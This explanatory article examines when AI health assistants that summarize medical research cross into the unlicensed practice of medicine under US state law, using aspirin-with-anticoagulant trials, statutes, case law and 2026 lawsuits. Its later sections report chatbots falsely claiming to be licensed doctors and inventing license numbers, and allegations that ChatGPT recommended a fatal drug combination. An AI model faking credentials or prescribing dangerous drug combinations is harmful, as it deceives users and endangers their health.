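# AI summaries of medical research and the unlicensed practice of medicine

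## Summarizing studies, giving advice and the laws that apply

An AI health assistant is a program that answers questions about health using a language model (software that learns from large amounts of text to write replies). Some are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and others are products that companies sell for health use. Doctors and the public both use them to find out what medical research shows. This task, called literature synthesis, involves finding, summarizing and combining published studies on a question.

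In the United States, anyone may summarize medical research, but every state forbids the unlicensed practice of medicine, which means doing, or claiming authority to do, what state law reserves for licensed physicians.

Summarizing studies and giving medical advice were easier to tell apart before chatbots. The law firm Epstein Becker Green, comparing two AI products that launched in January 2026, pointed out that the health website WebMD gave every visitor the same articles, while the new assistants can draw on a user's own medical records and tailor each reply. A person can ask such an assistant to summarize some trials, then ask what to do about their own medication. The law may treat the two replies very differently, and no single legal test separates them.

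### The evidence on aspirin with an anticoagulant

For example, a common question in cardiology is whether someone with stable coronary disease who already takes an anticoagulant should also take aspirin. People with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that lets clots form in the heart, often take an anticoagulant to prevent strokes. People with coronary disease, a narrowing of the arteries that feed the heart, often take aspirin, which keeps blood platelets from clumping. Many people have both conditions. About 15% of patients with stable coronary disease also need a long-term anticoagulant, according to *Antithrombotic Management in Patients with Chronic Coronary Syndrome Receiving Oral Anticoagulation* (Dromas, Janah and colleagues, 2026). Each drug raises the risk of bleeding, and taking both raises it further.

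For years many doctors kept such patients on both for fear of another heart attack or a clot in a stent (the mesh tube that holds a treated artery open). *A Clinical Framework for Antithrombotic Review in Anticoagulated Patients* (Sanjogita, Qaiser and Ali, 2026) details the results of two trials that did much to change this practice. AFIRE, a Japanese trial from 2019, assigned 2,236 patients to the anticoagulant rivaroxaban alone or to rivaroxaban plus one antiplatelet drug, which was aspirin for about 70% of the second group. The rate of strokes, heart attacks, deaths and related events was 4.14% a year on rivaroxaban alone and 5.75% on the combination. The rates of major bleeding were 1.62% and 2.76%.

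AQUATIC, a French trial from 2025, tested aspirin specifically. Its 872 patients had a stent more than six months old and a high risk of further clots, and were taking a long-term anticoagulant. Half added 100 mg of aspirin a day and half added a placebo, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The American College of Cardiology (2025) reported that over a median of about two years, 73 patients on aspirin (16.9%) died of cardiovascular causes or had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, against 53 (12.1%) on placebo. Major bleeding was three times as common with aspirin (10.2% against 3.4%), and more patients on aspirin died (13.4% against 8.4%). The investigators stopped both trials early because more patients were dying on the combination.

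In two other recent trials, EPIC-CAD (South Korea, 2024) and ADAPT AF-DES (South Korea, 2025), patients on an anticoagulant alone also did better overall than patients who added an antiplatelet drug, mainly because they bled less. CRTonline reported that Mattia Galli and colleagues then pooled six trials with 5,924 patients and found less bleeding and fewer cardiovascular deaths on the anticoagulant alone, with no increase in events from blocked arteries. European and American guidelines already recommended dropping the antiplatelet drug about a year after a stent. After AQUATIC, the European Society of Cardiology (2025) went further and said doctors should discourage aspirin in patients like those in that trial.

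So most people in this position should not also take aspirin, but someone with a recent stent may still need both drugs for a while. AFIRE excluded patients who had previously had a clot inside a stent, and the trials provide very little evidence about people who take an anticoagulant because of a mechanical heart valve or clots in the veins.

### How an assistant turns studies into an answer

An assistant that synthesizes literature first converts the user's plain words into queries and uses them to search a database such as PubMed, the US government's index of biomedical papers, or articles licensed from publishers. It then selects the relevant studies, summarizes each one, combines them into an overall statement and adds citations.

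Errors can enter at every step, and the aspirin question makes them easy to make at most steps. A search will turn up ADAPT AF-DES because it matches nearly every term, but that trial tested clopidogrel, not aspirin. A short summary of AQUATIC may omit that the trial stopped early, and stopping early tends to exaggerate an effect. Combining the results is harder still because the trials measured different outcomes. AFIRE's main outcome included death from any cause, EPIC-CAD's included bleeding, and AQUATIC's included only cardiovascular deaths, so "better overall" means something different in each.

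Even experts' own summaries need to be read carefully. Dromas and colleagues conclude that the combination brings "increased mortality", but earlier in the review they report that pooled analyses of the trials found only a non-significant trend toward more deaths. The deaths in AFIRE and AQUATIC lend support to both statements, but an assistant that relied only on the conclusion would give a more confident answer than one that used the whole review.

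Citations help a reader check all this, up to a point. In July 2026 OpenEvidence (2026), whose assistant is popular with American doctors, added a feature that grades the strength of the evidence under each answer. The medical blog IA médicale, in *OpenEvidence* (2026), repeated a warning from an editorial in the medical journal *JAMA* that a reference does not guarantee that the answer interprets the study correctly, or that the study applies to the patient. How often assistants get these steps right is disputed. Spichak, a correspondent for the publisher JMIR, described the heated argument that followed when general-purpose models outscored OpenEvidence on benchmarks.

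### The five requests

An assistant can do everything up to this point without a single fact about the user. The same question can also come in forms that bring the user in, a little more each time:

1. What do the trials show about adding aspirin to an anticoagulant in stable coronary disease?
2. What do they show for people over 75 with an old stent?
3. Here are my age, my test results and my drugs. What does the evidence say about people like me?
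4. Should I stop taking aspirin?
5. Give me a plan for stopping, or change my prescription.

Request 1 is a question about published studies, and a good medical librarian could help with it. Request 2 is still about a group, but there is less evidence to answer it. The trials cover old stents fairly well, since the median patient in most of them had received a stent three to four and a half years earlier. But Sanjogita and colleagues caution that results for any one subgroup are much less certain than the overall result. A 78-year-old with an old stent who types request 2 is also describing their own case without saying so, and the assistant cannot tell that user from a student writing an essay.

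In request 3 the user gives personal facts, though the wording still asks about "people like me". A useful reply has to match those facts to the trials. Sanjogita and colleagues list what a clinician would check: why the patient takes an anticoagulant, whether the dose suits their kidneys, when they last had a heart attack or stent, whether a stent has ever clotted, and whether anemia, past bleeding or other medicines such as anti-inflammatory painkillers change the balance. They offer the list as an untested aid, not as a rule that gives the answer. A user who doesn't know that an old stent clot matters may not mention it.

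Request 4 asks for individualized advice, which is a recommendation about what a particular person should do based on that person's own facts. It can differ very little from request 3. If an assistant replies that patients with the user's history died more often when they took aspirin, most readers will take this as a recommendation. Americans can buy low-dose aspirin without a prescription, so a user can act on the reply the same evening without involving a doctor.

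Request 5 asks for a set of instructions or for the act itself. A clinician who stops a patient's aspirin would record the reason, tell the other prescribers, correct the medication lists and explain which warning signs to watch for. The patient also has to stop the right drug, because stopping the anticoagulant by mistake would remove their protection against stroke. Hooper, Lundy & Bookman's *OpenAI and Anthropic Launch Health-Focused Version of Consumer LLMs* (2026) describes a pilot approved by Utah in which an AI agent from the company Doctronic renews routine prescriptions for about 190 medications, with physicians reviewing the first 250 in each drug class. Renewing a drug is a more limited decision than stopping one, but in both cases the software acts on a patient's treatment instead of only giving information about it.

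A cardiologist could also make each request about a patient, asking, for example, "My patient is 78 and takes apixaban and aspirin. Should I stop the aspirin?" The assistant could give the cardiologist and the patient identical replies. But the cardiologist can read the trials, examine the patient and order missing tests, and is professionally responsible for the decision.

### Products for clinicians and products for the public

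OpenEvidence is built around the cardiologist's version. According to Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026), which drew on NBC News reporting, users need the identification number that the federal government gives to licensed providers to sign up, and advertisements from drug and device companies pay for the free service. The company presents its product as more than a library, writing in 2025 that it "helps clinicians make high-stakes clinical decisions at the point of care".

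On December 3, 2026, OpenEvidence announced that any American hospital or practice could connect the assistant to its electronic health records for free (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). The connected version shows published evidence beside data about the individual patient, such as several years of blood pressure readings. At Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital system, over 60% of queries drew on the patient's record six months after launch, according to company figures in Pennic (2026), *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*, so most queries there already look more like request 3 than request 1.

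Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine* (2026) summarizes the best usage figures, which come from a study published in *JAMA* on October 15, 2026. About 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners had used OpenEvidence since January 2024, sending 270 million queries. Monthly users rose from 355 to 703,265 by June 2026. Clinical decisions, mostly about treatment and management, were the subject of 51.9% of queries, and diagnosis of 13.9%. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence, and the journal's publisher licenses content to it, as IA médicale noted. These ties are a reason for some caution, although the study measured only who used the tool and for what, not whether its answers were right.

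OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health for the public on January 7, 2026, starting with a small group of users. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) described a separate space inside ChatGPT where people could connect medical records and wellness apps and use search and "deep research", its tool for longer literature searches. On July 23 the company opened a redesigned version, Health in ChatGPT, to American adults. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that more than 300 million people now bring health questions to ChatGPT each week, up from the 230 million the company gave in January. OpenAI redesigned the product because more than 70% of early users' health conversations took place outside the separate space. With the user's permission, ChatGPT can now draw on connected records in any conversation, so one chat can easily include both a general question about aspirin trials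 and the user's own medication list.

According to OpenAI's help page, *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), Health "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment" and cannot change a provider's records, which rules out the second half of request 5. The company's own examples go somewhat further than the disclaimer might suggest. The January announcement offered "advice on how to approach your diet and workout routine", and the July one pictured a chat that recommended a 25-minute brisk walk after dinner because of the user's recent activity. That is individualized advice, though harmless. Regulators seem unlikely to object to the walk, but they might object to the same sort of reply about aspirin.

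Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare followed on January 11, 2026 and serves both businesses and consumers. Its business tools connect to PubMed, Medicare's database of coverage rules, the standard list of diagnosis codes and the federal registry of providers. Hospitals and insurers can use them for work such as approving treatments in advance and appealing refused claims, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic advertises answers that users can trace to a source and check before acting. Paying subscribers in the United States can connect health records, lab results and data from their phones, and Claude can summarize their medical history, explain test results and help them prepare questions for a doctor, according to Femtech Insider. Like OpenAI, Anthropic refers users to health professionals for personal guidance.

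### Who enforces which law

Four bodies of law are relevant to these products. State licensing law defines the practice of medicine and forbids practicing it without a license. State medical boards discipline physicians, and boards, attorneys general and prosecutors can act against unlicensed people. Free speech law, under the First Amendment, limits how far any government can restrict what people say or publish about health. No agency enforces it; a person or company raises it in court, and judges decide. Federal device law covers products that diagnose or treat disease, including some software. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces it and looks largely at a product's intended use, the purpose for which its maker offers it. Tort law allows an injured person to sue for compensation, and judges and juries apply it case by case after the harm has happened.

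Congress gave FDA power over the products that companies sell and left the licensing and discipline of doctors to the states. Courts settle the limits of both powers and hear injured patients' claims. This long-standing arrangement is fairly easy to apply when the product is a pacemaker and the advice comes from a person. But an assistant that answers request 4 is a product that gives advice, so a medical board, FDA and an injured user's lawyer could all take an interest in the same reply. Other rules also affect these products, including the Federal Trade Commission's rules against deceptive practices and state privacy laws, but they mainly cover honest marketing and data handling.

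Who is asking matters in several of these areas of law. When the cardiologist asks, a licensed physician still makes the decision. Congress has exempted from device law some software that advises health care professionals, but the exemption does not cover software that advises patients. In tort, the maker of a drug or device can often meet its duty to warn by warning the doctor. When the patient asks the same question alone at home, no doctor is there to make the decision or receive the warning.

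## How state statutes define the practice of medicine

Prosecutors and medical boards can usually bring a case of unlicensed practice under either of two rules. The first forbids unlicensed people to diagnose, treat or prescribe, whatever they call themselves. An AI assistant that tells a user to stop taking aspirin might break this rule. The second forbids unlicensed people to present themselves as physicians, even if they never treat anyone. An AI assistant that introduces itself as a cardiologist might break this one.

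Virtually every state has such prohibitions, according to *Character flaw*, a 2026 commentary from the law firm McDermott. Their wording varies, and some of the differences matter a good deal for software.

### Four statutes compared

| State | Conduct the statute reserves for physicians | Payment required? | Harm required? | Criminal penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Practicing medicine, which includes diagnosis and treatment; attempting to offer to practice | No | No | First offense: up to six months in jail, a fine of up to $2,000, or both |
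| California | Diagnosing, treating, operating, prescribing; practicing any system of treating the sick | No | No | Up to a year in county jail or a felony term, a fine of up to $10,000, or both |
| Texas | Diagnosing, treating, offering to treat, attempting a cure | Yes, unless the person publicly claims to be a physician | No, but causing harm is a separate offense | Third-degree felony |
| New York | Diagnosing, treating, operating, prescribing; offering to practice | No | No | Class E felony |

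Pennsylvania has the broadest definition. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), which opened a lawsuit against a chatbot company, quotes the two main sections of the state's Medical Practice Act. One bars everyone except medical doctors from practicing medicine, purporting to practice it or claiming authority to practice it. The other lets a court order an unlicensed person to stop, without proof that anyone was injured. The act, as reproduced by FindLaw, defines medicine as an art and science that aims to cure disease and preserve health, including diagnosis and treatment "in any manner whatsoever". Read literally, that definition could cover a cookbook, so its reach depends largely on how judges narrow it. FindLaw's *§ 422.39. Penalties* states that a repeat offender faces six months to a year in jail, a fine of $5,000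 to $20,000, or both, and that the medical board can impose a civil penalty of up to $1,000.

Justia's *CA Bus & Prof Code § 2052* (2024) sets out California's ban on unlicensed medical practice, which covers any "physical or mental condition" of any person, including a blemish. Anyone who helps someone else break the law faces the same punishment. Prosecutors can charge the offense as a felony or a misdemeanor.

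Texas is the only one of the four states where charging for the service matters. Under the definition in FindLaw's copy of the Texas code, someone who diagnoses or treats a disease is practicing medicine only if they publicly claim to be a physician or charge for the service "directly or indirectly". This does not cover a neighbor who suggests a cold remedy, but it is harder to apply to an AI assistant. Anthropic offers its health-records features to paying subscribers, which looks like a charge, but many people use chatbots for free. A prosecutor could argue that a company with income from advertisements or subscriptions charges indirectly for every answer. The company could reply that it has not charged a user who pays nothing.

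The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 165. Penalties* makes practicing medicine in violation of the state's rules a felony and counts each day as a new offense. A separate section makes it an offense to practice without a license and cause physical, psychological or financial harm. Defendants could use this overlap to argue that the felony for unlicensed practice was meant for harmful cases, although the general section doesn't mention harm. The attorney general can also seek $1,000 per violation per day, and the medical board can ask a court for an injunction or, after a hearing, issue its own order to stop.

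Texas also has two exemptions that fit much of what AI assistants do. *Tex. Occ. Code Section 151.054* protects "the dissemination of information relating to self-care", and *Tex. Occ. Code Section 151.053* protects advice about food and dietary supplements. Neither authorizes anyone to practice medicine, so they help most with general information and leave open whether tailored advice is allowed.

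New York has the shortest definition, a single sentence in the New York State Education Department's *Article 131*. It lists the four acts in the table and applies them to any disease, injury or other physical condition, but does not specify when a conversation becomes a diagnosis or a prescription. The department's *Article 130 General Provisions Subarticle 4, Unauthorized Acts* contains the enforcement provisions, including civil penalties of up to $5,000 per violation and orders to repay money.

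### What a prosecutor must prove

The conduct rule can require little proof. The Court of Appeals of Indiana held in *State ex rel. Medical Licensing Bd. of Indiana v. Stetina* (1985) that the state had to show only that the defendant practiced medicine and had no license. In New York, a prosecutor needs to prove just one prohibited act, not a general course of conduct. This standard is demanding for a product that answers health questions from millions of people, because one bad reply could in theory be enough. A Texas prosecutor must also prove that the defendant either charged for the service or publicly claimed to be a physician.

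Under the representation rule, a prosecutor must prove that the defendant claimed to be able or authorized to practice medicine, but need not prove that the defendant provided care. Pennsylvania's version covers the use of a title such as "physician" or "doctor of medicine" and any other way of claiming authority to practice. Texas's covers statements made on stationery, in advertisements, "or in any other manner". In New York, unauthorized use of a professional title is a misdemeanor, but holding oneself out as able to practice is a felony. California's statute lists advertising and holding oneself out as practicing in the same sentence as diagnosing and treating.

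A prosecutor can charge someone in the same case with practicing medicine without a license and with claiming to be a practitioner. In *Commonwealth v. Read* (1921), decided by the Superior Court of Pennsylvania, the indictment charged the defendant with practicing medicine, presenting himself as a practitioner, using a doctor's title and diagnosing disease.

Disclosing that one is not a doctor is a good defense under the representation rule but may not be one under the conduct rule. California allows some unlicensed practitioners to work under certain conditions. According to the California Board of Naturopathic Medicine's *FAQs*, they must tell each client in writing that they have no license, and the client must confirm this in writing. Even then, they may not diagnose. A chatbot's notice that it is not a doctor, or that it is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment", as OpenAI puts it,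 has the same limit, because it doesn't change whether the chatbot's replies contain diagnoses.

### How courts judged human defendants

Long before chatbots, courts had to decide when talking about health counted as practicing medicine. In 1984 an undercover investigator, Patricia Alder, visited Janice Stetina, a nutrition counselor in Indiana, at her home and complained of cramps, a dry mouth, tension and stress. Stetina had Alder fill out two questionnaires and examined her eyes with a chart used in iridology, whose practitioners claim to find illness in the iris. Stetina said the law did not let her diagnose illness, so she was only looking for "clues" or "hints". She then reported a sugar problem, a tendency to anemia, poor circulation and a stretched colon, among other things. As remedies, she suggested mineral water, kelp, more raw food and a colonic irrigation, for which she charged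 $20.

In 1985, the Court of Appeals of Indiana reversed the trial judge's ruling that the state had not proved its case. It held that Stetina had diagnosed Alder from the questionnaires and the eye examination and then prescribed a course of treatment. Calling the findings "clues" did not help her. Her lack of advertising did not help her either, because she had been willing to diagnose and treat a person she had never met.

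The trial court then heard Stetina's side and issued an injunction, which the Court of Appeals of Indiana upheld in *Stetina v. State ex rel. Medical Licensing Board of Indiana* (1987). The injunction barred Stetina from examining, diagnosing or treating anyone, and from selling people products based on her own assessment of their needs, but she could still lecture to the public about nutrition and sell health products. So she could tell an audience that kelp is good for digestion and sell it to anyone who asked, but she could not sell it to Alder as the remedy for Alder's digestion. An author who recommends kelp to every reader of a book seems to be in the same position as the lecturer.

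Stetina argued that under this reading of Indiana's statute, even advising someone to "take a walk every day" would count as practicing medicine. The judges declined to speculate about hypothetical prosecutions. OpenAI's example of a chat recommending a brisk walk after dinner would raise the same objection, which the Indiana ruling does not settle.

The judges also rejected the idea that the law is aimed only at frauds. In their view, it protects people "in their relationships with professionals to whom they entrust medical judgments", which includes protection from unlicensed people who mean well and even from some who are skilled. A company could not rely on the Indiana decision to argue that accurate advice is exempt.

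Sellers of health products have usually faced less legal risk than people who recommend them to a patient. In *Commonwealth v. Seibert*, a 1918 Pennsylvania case, the court explained that the legislature was concerned about the unregulated practice of medicine, not the sale of drugs and remedies. An Indiana court quoted at length from a 1978 Mississippi case about a chiropractor named Norville, who pointed out that anyone can buy vitamins without a prescription. The Mississippi Supreme Court agreed but said this was irrelevant. Norville was practicing medicine without a license because he prescribed vitamins to cure an ailment, for compensation. A shop that sells vitamins on request does not do this, and neither does a friend who suggests them for a cold and expects no money. The court worried that patients might take a remedy for a disease they didn't have, or put off seeing a doctor because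 they thought the vitamins were curing them.

Under this reasoning, the fact that anyone can buy a product does not make it lawful for an unlicensed person to prescribe it. A company would therefore have difficulty arguing that low-dose aspirin is outside the rule because drugstores sell it freely.

The California Court of Appeal case *Board of Medical Quality Assurance v. Andrews* (1989) concerned Arthur Andrews, who ran a fasting retreat near Hollister as the head of a religious group. He took guests' medical histories, checked their blood pressure and pulse, listened to their hearts, and supervised water-only fasts. David and Roberta Pressman paid $5,400 and fasted for 46 days. Andrews had told Roberta to stop taking her medication for acne and menstrual pain. Vitamin starvation left both Pressmans with lasting neurological damage, and another guest died after a supervised fast.

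The trial court found that Andrews and his group had practiced medicine through physical examinations, comments on people's conditions, claims that fasting cures illness, and advice about fasting and medications. Its injunction banned "advice or counsel regarding use of medications", which describes request 4 almost exactly. The defendants argued on appeal that religion exempted them, and lost. But they did not contest that they had practiced medicine, so the appeals court did not have to decide whether advice about medications would have been enough without the examinations and supervised fasts.

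Defendants have won some of these cases. The Andrews opinion describes *Northrup v. Superior Court* (1987), in which another California appeals court held that a state exemption for religious practice protected an uncertified midwife, even though two of the three births were stillbirths. The Andrews court disagreed with that reading. In *Kaminsky v. Medical Licensing Bd. of Indiana*, Indiana judges upheld a judgment for Roma Lee, whom the state had accused of practicing medicine without authorization. Northrup won because of an exemption, so that case does little to show when providing information becomes practicing medicine. Stetina's partial win, the right to lecture and sell, is more useful to the maker of an AI assistant.

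In the cases the state won, the defendants generally took a history or examined someone, named a condition and recommended a remedy for that person, usually for money. Patients also trusted them to make a medical judgment, often over repeated visits. Because so many of these facts appeared together, the cases do not establish whether a tailored recommendation is enough by itself to count as practicing medicine. An AI assistant can take a history, name a condition and suggest a remedy. It can read lab results but cannot listen to a heart, and whether it charges depends on the product.

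Companies can point out that in 1987 the Court of Appeals of Indiana said the ban on treatment seemed to center on physically intrusive acts such as colonic irrigation. But the court noted in the same passage that the injunction also covered collecting information for treatment. An assistant has to ask about the user's medical history to answer the aspirin question well. Asking more questions is likely to make its answer safer, but it also makes the conversation more like Stetina's questionnaire.

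### Whether software or its maker can practice medicine

The statutes were written for human practitioners. In Pennsylvania, a "medical doctor" is an individual with a license. New York requires an applicant for a license to hold a degree, pass an examination, be at least 21 and have good moral character. A program cannot meet these conditions, and nobody can fine or jail it, so any realistic case has to be against the company or people who run the program.

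The conduct rule applies most clearly to companies in California. Justia's *Business and Professions Code Section 2030-2041* (2010) defines a "person" to include partnerships and corporations. In Texas, "person" means an individual unless a provision expressly includes organizations, and the definition of practicing medicine refers only to a "person". A company could argue that it cannot practice medicine in Texas, but this argument would not work against the state's representation rule, which names corporations. In Pennsylvania, the criminal penalties apply to "the responsible officer or employee of any corporation" that breaks the act, which suggests that the legislature expected companies to break it.

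A prosecutor might instead accuse the company of helping someone else practice without a license, which is a crime in California and New York. That charge normally requires another person who practiced without a license. If the program is not a person, the company has not helped anyone practice, and the prosecutor has to show that the program's replies are the company's own acts.

At least one California decision suggests that courts may not readily accept a company's defense that it only built and sold the product. ILRC's *B&P C 2052*, a guide to the immigration consequences of California crimes, describes *People v. Perry* (2010), in which an appeals court upheld the conviction of a man who owned a medical marijuana practice but treated no patients himself. The court reasoned that the statute does not separate practicing medicine from managing the business. The opinion is unpublished, so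 other courts generally cannot rely on it as precedent. The case also involved an ordinary practice with human patients and staff.

Even if a company counts as a person, it usually can't solve the problem by getting a license. Many states bar the corporate practice of medicine, so an ordinary business may not practice medicine or employ physicians to treat its customers. The bar is meant to keep investors from steering doctors' decisions. States make exceptions for some organizations. New York lets certain nonprofit insurers employ physicians and lets physicians form professional corporations. Texas certifies some nonprofit health organizations under the Texas Legislature's *Chapter 162. Regulation of Practice of Medicine*. A technology company that wanted doctors to approve its assistant's answers would have to fit within an exception or contract with a separate medical practice. Otherwise,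 in states with a strict bar, hiring doctors to make the product safer could create a second legal problem.

A user in Houston may get an answer from a company in San Francisco that runs its software on servers in Oregon, which raises the question of where the practice takes place. In its *Telemedicine FAQs*, the Texas malpractice insurer TMLT tells physicians to check the law of the state where the patient is during care. Similarly, under Public.Law's *Tex. Occ. Code Section 151.056*, a person outside Texas who uses an electronic medium to perform part of a patient's care is practicing medicine in Texas if the act would affect the patient's diagnosis or treatment.

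That rule was written for a radiologist in another state who reads a Texan's X-ray, and it may not fit a chatbot. It covers acts that are part of a "patient care service initiated in this state", and a company could argue that a chat at home is not one. If the patient's location does determine which state's law applies, the same reply about aspirin could be lawful for a non-paying user in Texas and unlawful for one in California. The company would then have to follow the strictest state's rule everywhere or vary its answers by state.

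### The five requests under the two rules

Whether an assistant breaks the representation rule depends on how it is presented, regardless of which of the five requests it answers. An assistant that claims to be a licensed physician could break the rule while answering request 1, and one that makes no such claim could answer request 5 without breaking it. The exact wording of the statute still matters in borderline cases. In New York, for example, "offering" to practice medicine or claiming to be able to practice it is enough to break the rule, so a company that advertised its assistant as a replacement for a cardiologist would be taking a risk even if the assistant never used the title "physician".

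Under the conduct rule, request 1 is safe in all four states. A summary of the aspirin trials is not a diagnosis or a prescription, and it closely resembles the lectures Stetina was free to give. Request 2 should be safe too, because it concerns people over 75 with an old stent as a group. The answer does not become personal because the user is 78, at least while the assistant has no way of knowing the user's age.

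Request 3 is the hardest to classify because the user supplies a medical history and the assistant matches it to the evidence. If the assistant reports what the trials found and which kinds of patients they excluded, the reply is still mostly information. If it concludes that the user belongs to the group that does better without aspirin, it has assessed an individual's needs, which the Indiana injunction barred Stetina from doing before a sale. A prosecutor would have a stronger case if the assistant had asked for the history or, in Texas, if the user had paid.

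A direct answer to request 4 probably falls within the wording of the conduct rule in California, New York and Pennsylvania. "Yes, stop taking the aspirin" recommends a change of treatment to one person based on that person's condition, much as Andrews did when he told Roberta Pressman to stop her medication. In Texas, the result would also depend on payment. A company's best defenses would be that it is not a person who practices, that no court has treated words alone as enough, or that the First Amendment protects the reply. An assistant that responds to request 4 by explaining the evidence and telling the user to ask their cardiologist has in effect answered request 3 instead.

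Request 5 is the clearest case. A personal plan for stopping a drug is treatment in any ordinary sense, and changing a prescription is prescribing. California and New York explicitly include prescribing in their definitions, and Texas and Pennsylvania would most likely treat it as part of treatment. Software that did either without a licensed prescriber or special permission from the state would be hard to defend.

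The conduct rule covers much less of what the assistant does when a cardiologist makes the same requests about a patient, because the cardiologist is licensed and treats the patient. The assistant's reply is closer to a textbook or a colleague's opinion, even when it names the drug and the patient's age. That changes if the software itself acts on the reply, for instance by altering the prescription before the cardiologist approves it.

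## Lawsuits that accuse chatbots of practicing medicine

In 2026 a state medical board, several ChatGPT users and the families of users who died filed lawsuits accusing chatbots of practicing medicine without a license. Pennsylvania's suit against Character Technologies relies on the representation rule, because a chatbot on the company's Character.AI service claimed to be a licensed doctor. The private suits, all against OpenAI, are closer to the conduct rule because they concern the health advice ChatGPT gave people. The plaintiffs' accounts of these chats are allegations, and OpenAI may dispute them.

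### Pennsylvania's suit over a chatbot psychiatrist

Character.AI lets users create characters and chat with characters made by others. The Pennsylvania Department of State sued its owner in the state's Commonwealth Court on May 1, 2026 (case 220 MD 2026). A department investigator had opened a free account in Harrisburg and searched for "psychiatry". From the many results, he chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." By April 17, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

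The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked whether it could assess him for medication, and it replied, "Well technically, I could. It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London, practiced for seven years and registered with Britain's General Medical Council. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it said it was licensed there too and gave the number PS306189, which is not a valid Pennsylvania medical license number.

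The state makes a single claim, under its Medical Practice Act, and asks the court to order the company to stop practicing medicine unlawfully. It does not ask for damages or a fine. In announcing the suit, Pennsylvania Governor Shapiro's administration said it also wanted a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. The suit was the first enforcement action from the department's investigation of companion chatbots, for which it has a 12-member task force.

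Pennsylvania does not allege that Emilie injured anyone or gave medically wrong replies, and the statute requires neither. The character's 45,500 interactions show that it was popular, but not how many users wanted medical help or asked about a license.

Character Technologies could argue that users write the characters and are responsible for what the characters claim to be. The state argues that the company itself practices medicine by "allowing" a character to talk with the public while posing as a doctor. The license number helps the state because, although a user may have given Emilie the title of psychiatrist, the company's model probably made up the number during the conversation.

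The company's other likely defense is its disclaimers against relying on characters for professional advice. Disclaimers usually help under the representation rule. But in this case, a user asked directly whether the character had a license and got a false answer, so a court would have to decide whether a general disclaimer outweighs that answer.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Federal bankruptcy law pauses most lawsuits against a bankrupt company, but it lets governments continue cases that enforce their regulatory powers, and Pennsylvania's case probably qualifies. A change of owner may affect the case more than the bankruptcy does. In December, the company announced that a buyer had won its platform at auction, subject to court approval, and that the service would keep running. If the court approves the sale, Pennsylvania might need an order that also binds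 the buyer.

### What a false license claim leaves open

Health law and bioethics scholars Roee Amir, Vardit Ravitsky and Glenn Cohen believe the case is the first a state medical board has brought against an AI chatbot under a medical practice act (*The Limits of Unauthorized-Practice in Regulating Mental Health AI*, Petrie-Flom Center). Kentucky's attorney general had sued the same company in January, but under consumer protection and privacy laws.

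Amir, Ravitsky and Cohen consider the Emilie case "close to the archetypal case" for this kind of enforcement, since the chatbot claimed a title, training and a license. They expect few others like it. Most companies already disclaim medical advice, and a chatbot that invents credentials is more likely the result of a design mistake than a deliberate business decision. Companies can fix that mistake and now have a good reason to do so.

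If companies fix it, regulators will have to rely on the conduct rule and decide when a conversation becomes the practice of medicine. The essay explains why this is especially hard in mental health, where talking is the treatment. A chatbot can move from sympathy to assessment to something like therapy without a clear break. Human practice also leaves outward signs, such as an appointment, a fee or a clinic, whereas a chatbot subscription costs the same whether the user wants help with homework or with depression.

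This argument fits the older cases well, since Stetina charged a fee and Andrews ran a paid retreat. But a chat about depression may have no such outward signs and still affect the user just as much.

The prediction that false credentials will soon disappear looks less certain. In June 2026 Jaxon White, a reporter for the news organization Spotlight PA, repeated the state's experiment on other role-playing and companion services. He described hypothetical symptoms to characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI and asked for a diagnosis. White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* that characters on all five services gave a false Pennsylvania medical license number when prompted.

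White chose ready-made characters on some sites and, where necessary, entered a description that would produce a doctor. A company could reasonably object that a user who asks for a fictional doctor should expect one. But a false license number could mislead someone who uses the same character later, and the test took place a month after Pennsylvania had sued over exactly this behavior.

According to ArentFox Schiff's *AI in Health Care*, about 45 state attorneys general sent AI companies a letter in August 2025 warning that the companies could face legal consequences for harming children. In December 2025, attorneys general sent another letter warning about chatbots that flatter users or encourage their delusions. The letters do not create new legal duties, but they make it harder for a company to argue later that it did not know about a risk.

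### The death of Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old psychology student at the University of California, Merced, died of an overdose on May 31, 2025. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco on May 12, 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026), Nelson began using ChatGPT in 2023 for homework and computer problems. When he first asked about drugs, ChatGPT refused to help. His parents allege that this changed in 2024 with a new model, GPT-4o, which suggested drugs and doses based on the experience he wanted.

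The parents allege that on the day their son died, ChatGPT "actively recommended" combining the sedative Xanax with kratom, a plant-based supplement, and suggested that he could add the allergy drug Benadryl. ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son's drug-induced death* reports that ChatGPT allegedly recommended the Xanax to treat nausea caused by the kratom. Advice on getting high may not count as treating a disease, but recommending a prescription drug for a symptom looks much more like practicing medicine.

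In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, the parents' lawyers attribute Nelson's death to a combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom. They argue that ChatGPT never warned him that the mix could be fatal and that a licensed doctor who gave the same advice would face severe legal consequences.

The parents claim defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. They also bring claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and AB 489, the state's new law on AI and medical licenses. They want damages and an order requiring OpenAI to pause its health products.

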